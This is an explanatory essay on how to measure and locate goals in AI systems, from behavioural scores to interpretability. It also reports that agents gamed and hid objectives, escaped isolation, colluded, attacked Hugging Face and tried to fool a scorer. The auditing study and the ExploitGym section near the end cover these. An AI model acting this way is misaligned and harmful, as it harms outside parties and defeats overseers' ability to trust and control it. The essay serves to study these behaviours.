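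P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

One experiment used a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The test classified running in circles as device behaviour, along with turning whenever there was a wall in front. A triangle that set off for one balloon and then turned towards another looked like a device if the observer assumed that agents never change their goals, but very clearly like an agent if the observer assumed that they occasionally do.

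A system can score well on this test without predicting anything. Orseau and colleagues point out that the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves can play well without searching ahead, and "it wants to win" is a far simpler description of it than a list of its weights. Their test therefore detects pursued goals, whether or not they are articulate. It also doesn't show whether a goal is the intended one. Langosco and colleagues applied it to examples of navigation in a grid. A system that went to the goal's old location received a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, as high as one that found the new location. A system that had memorised a route and got stuck when it started somewhere else received 0.07.

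### How much does a goal help to predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time.

They compare the mouse with imaginary agents that pursue the cheese with every possible degree of reliability and are otherwise as random as possible. The best match is one that also goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this agent gives to the mouse's actual choices, minus the same figure for a coin toss:

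Best match: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Coin toss: ln 0.5 = −0.69

Score: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score the same, because the cheese's location predicts the mouse's choices just as well. A mouse that moved at random would score 0.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on which outcomes the observer measures. The water-carrying robot shows how misleading the result can be. Both corridors let the robot deliver the water, but it always takes corridor A, where it breaks the vase. If the observer measures only whether the water arrives and whether the vase breaks, the robot's choice at the fork scores 0 for delivering water and 0.69 for breaking the vase.

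Changing the building corrects this. If someone put the vase in corridor B on half the trips, the robot would still take corridor A, and its score for breaking the vase would fall to 0. If the observer also recorded how long deliveries take, the score for a quick delivery would be 0.69 in both cases.

The measure also doesn't reliably distinguish means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcome as for the final one. A low score also doesn't show that a system lacks the goal. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a small grid world, even perfect agents scored lower for reaching it, because a larger target is easier to hit by accident.

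They describe their score as the evidence that a set of outcomes provides about whether a system is goal-directed. That reading seems right. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin and the end of the level would get the same score, because the agent always reaches both or neither.

### In the eye of the beholder?

Rajcic and Søgaard, who argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, use the same mouse example to criticise this measure. In a maze without cheese, a mouse searching for it gets the same score as one wandering about. If one of two mice sees the other move away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. A measure designed for one agent in a passive environment doesn't account for this reasoning, and methods that do quickly require too much computation.

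They don't expect to find goals by looking inside a system either. A mouse that has learned to look for cheese may represent only something yellow, so part of what makes cheese its goal lies outside the mouse. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and tried to train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a reason not to expect each goal to have a recognisable signature in the weights, but it is little evidence about methods that record or change a network's activations as it works.

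The best reply is to accept that every score depends on the outcomes the observer chose to list and on assumptions about how an agent would pursue them. But once the observer has made those choices, it is an objective matter whether "the agent is after the coin" or "the agent is after the end of the level" better predicts its behaviour in the next hundred levels. Two observers who attribute different goals to the agent can look for a level in which those goals would lead to different behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to using the measures as practical tools, as long as researchers state their assumptions.

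Their objection is strongest for situations that nobody has tested. Rohin Shah makes a similar point about the intentional stance in a comment on jbkjr's post. If calling something an agent means only that we can predict its behaviour well by assigning it goals, we still need a reason to expect those predictions to hold in circumstances unlike any we have seen. An observer of CoinRun's training levels could have predicted every move by assuming that the agent wanted coins. jbkjr replies that we can require the predictions to hold in new circumstances too, but agrees that this takes further assumptions about how the system works.

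### Looking for the goal inside

Researchers have since been able to check such assumptions in one of the maze agents. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where it was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze.

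About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels that tracked where the cheese was. Raising the activation for another square often drew the mouse there, although this worked less well than moving the real cheese. They could also make the mouse largely ignore the cheese by subtracting the cheese's effect on the activations.

This is better evidence than a score based on behaviour, because it identifies something in the network that represents the cheese's location and helps to steer the mouse. The network pursued both the cheese and the corner, which suggests that asking which one it was aiming at was the wrong question. The channels represent where the cheese is now, but the experiment didn't test whether the network predicts what will happen when the mouse gets there. The goal may therefore be represented without being articulate.

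Researchers have also tried to find hidden objectives in language models. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted the automated graders in its training would score highly. The model read invented documents describing 52 quirks of these graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and was trained to exploit most of them. It also exploited some quirks it had only read about, which suggests it had learned a general objective and not just a list of habits.

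Four teams that hadn't been told the objective then tried to discover it. The three that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is encouraging, especially since models often deny such objectives when asked. But the training data included documents about the graders' quirks, and there may be no such evidence when a model picks up a goal by accident.

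### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

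OpenAI invited METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

The events themselves provide some of the best evidence for this. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks, but they kept going. They believed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The flag and a passing score normally go together, like the coin and the end of the level. Here the agents thought they could have the flag without a passing score, and they kept working toward the score.

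The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have just submitted the flag. An observer who knew how the scoring worked, and assumed that the agents knew too, would have had to invent some other goal to explain what they did.

The investigators also had the agents' written reasoning, and examined the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' transcripts. About 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or transcripts. Wijk and colleagues add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want transcripts for what they revealed about the scorer.

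Those numbers are less reliable than they look. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and far more text than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, and they didn't have time to check its classification of motives carefully. One of them half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that carried out the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

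The agents' written reasoning is probably more trustworthy than the answers they would have given if asked directly about their motives. Many of them wanted to tamper with the record of their actions to fool the scorer, but they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Still, written reasoning can leave out what actually drives a choice.

It is harder to say whether the agents wanted to help one another. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances, so that others could learn from the results. One of them, which thought it had little to lose because the scorer would reject it anyway, wrote: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another agent proposed one of these experiments but cancelled its own attempt because the risk to its task seemed too high. Wijk and colleagues found many agents sharing their discoveries with no benefit to themselves,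 and didn't notice any free-riding. But one researcher told them that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some circumstances, so the behaviour might have been a habit, a goal or both.

To decide between these explanations, someone would have to vary the agents' situation and see what they did. The investigators couldn't do this with the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Their work also didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

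The conclusion that most of the agents were trying to find out about the scorer is well supported, because it fits both what they wrote and the fact that they continued after they had the flag. The exact proportions and any claim about what the agents would have pursued in other circumstances are much less certain.

### Which predictions does a choice depend on?

If a system has a world model, an observer can edit the system's predictions instead of its surroundings. Suppose the observer deletes "water delivered" from the prediction robot's entry for the end of corridor A. The corridor's value falls from 0.81 to 0, and the robot takes corridor B. If the observer deletes "vase broken" instead, the value and the choice stay the same. The robot's choice therefore depends on whether it predicts delivering the water, not on whether it predicts breaking the vase.

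A choice can also hide a weak concern. If the penalty for breaking the vase is only 0.1, the robot takes corridor A whether or not its table includes the vase. To detect the concern, the observer has to bring the values of the two corridors closer together. If the robot predicted that corridor B took only four steps, B would be worth about 0.73, just above A's 0.72, and the robot would choose B. Deleting "vase broken" would then raise A to 0.81 and the robot would switch back to A, which would show that the vase mattered to it.

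This method can separate outcomes that always occur together in the world. In CoinRun's training levels, an observer could remove the coin from the agent's prediction and leave the end of the level in place, without building new levels. The observer could also separate means from ends by making the agent predict that a means will no longer achieve its end. Ward and colleagues' test of intention is similar, but it guarantees an outcome in the world instead of changing what the agent expects.

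The method works only if the observer can find the agent's predictions and those predictions guide its choices. The Sokoban agents' plans for the boxes meet both conditions fairly well. The map decoded from GPT-OSS-20B may not guide its choices. The model may also combine two outcomes in a single feature, in which case the observer can't remove one without the other.

Agents that reason in words write down some of their predictions, and an observer can edit these and run the agent again, much as Anthropic did with the record of Mythos 5's attack. If OpenAI's main model were available, researchers could restart some of its agents from just before they joined the attack and tell them that the scorer checked only the flag. An agent that wanted a passing score should submit its flag and stop, while one that mainly wanted to help the others might first tell them what the scorer checked.
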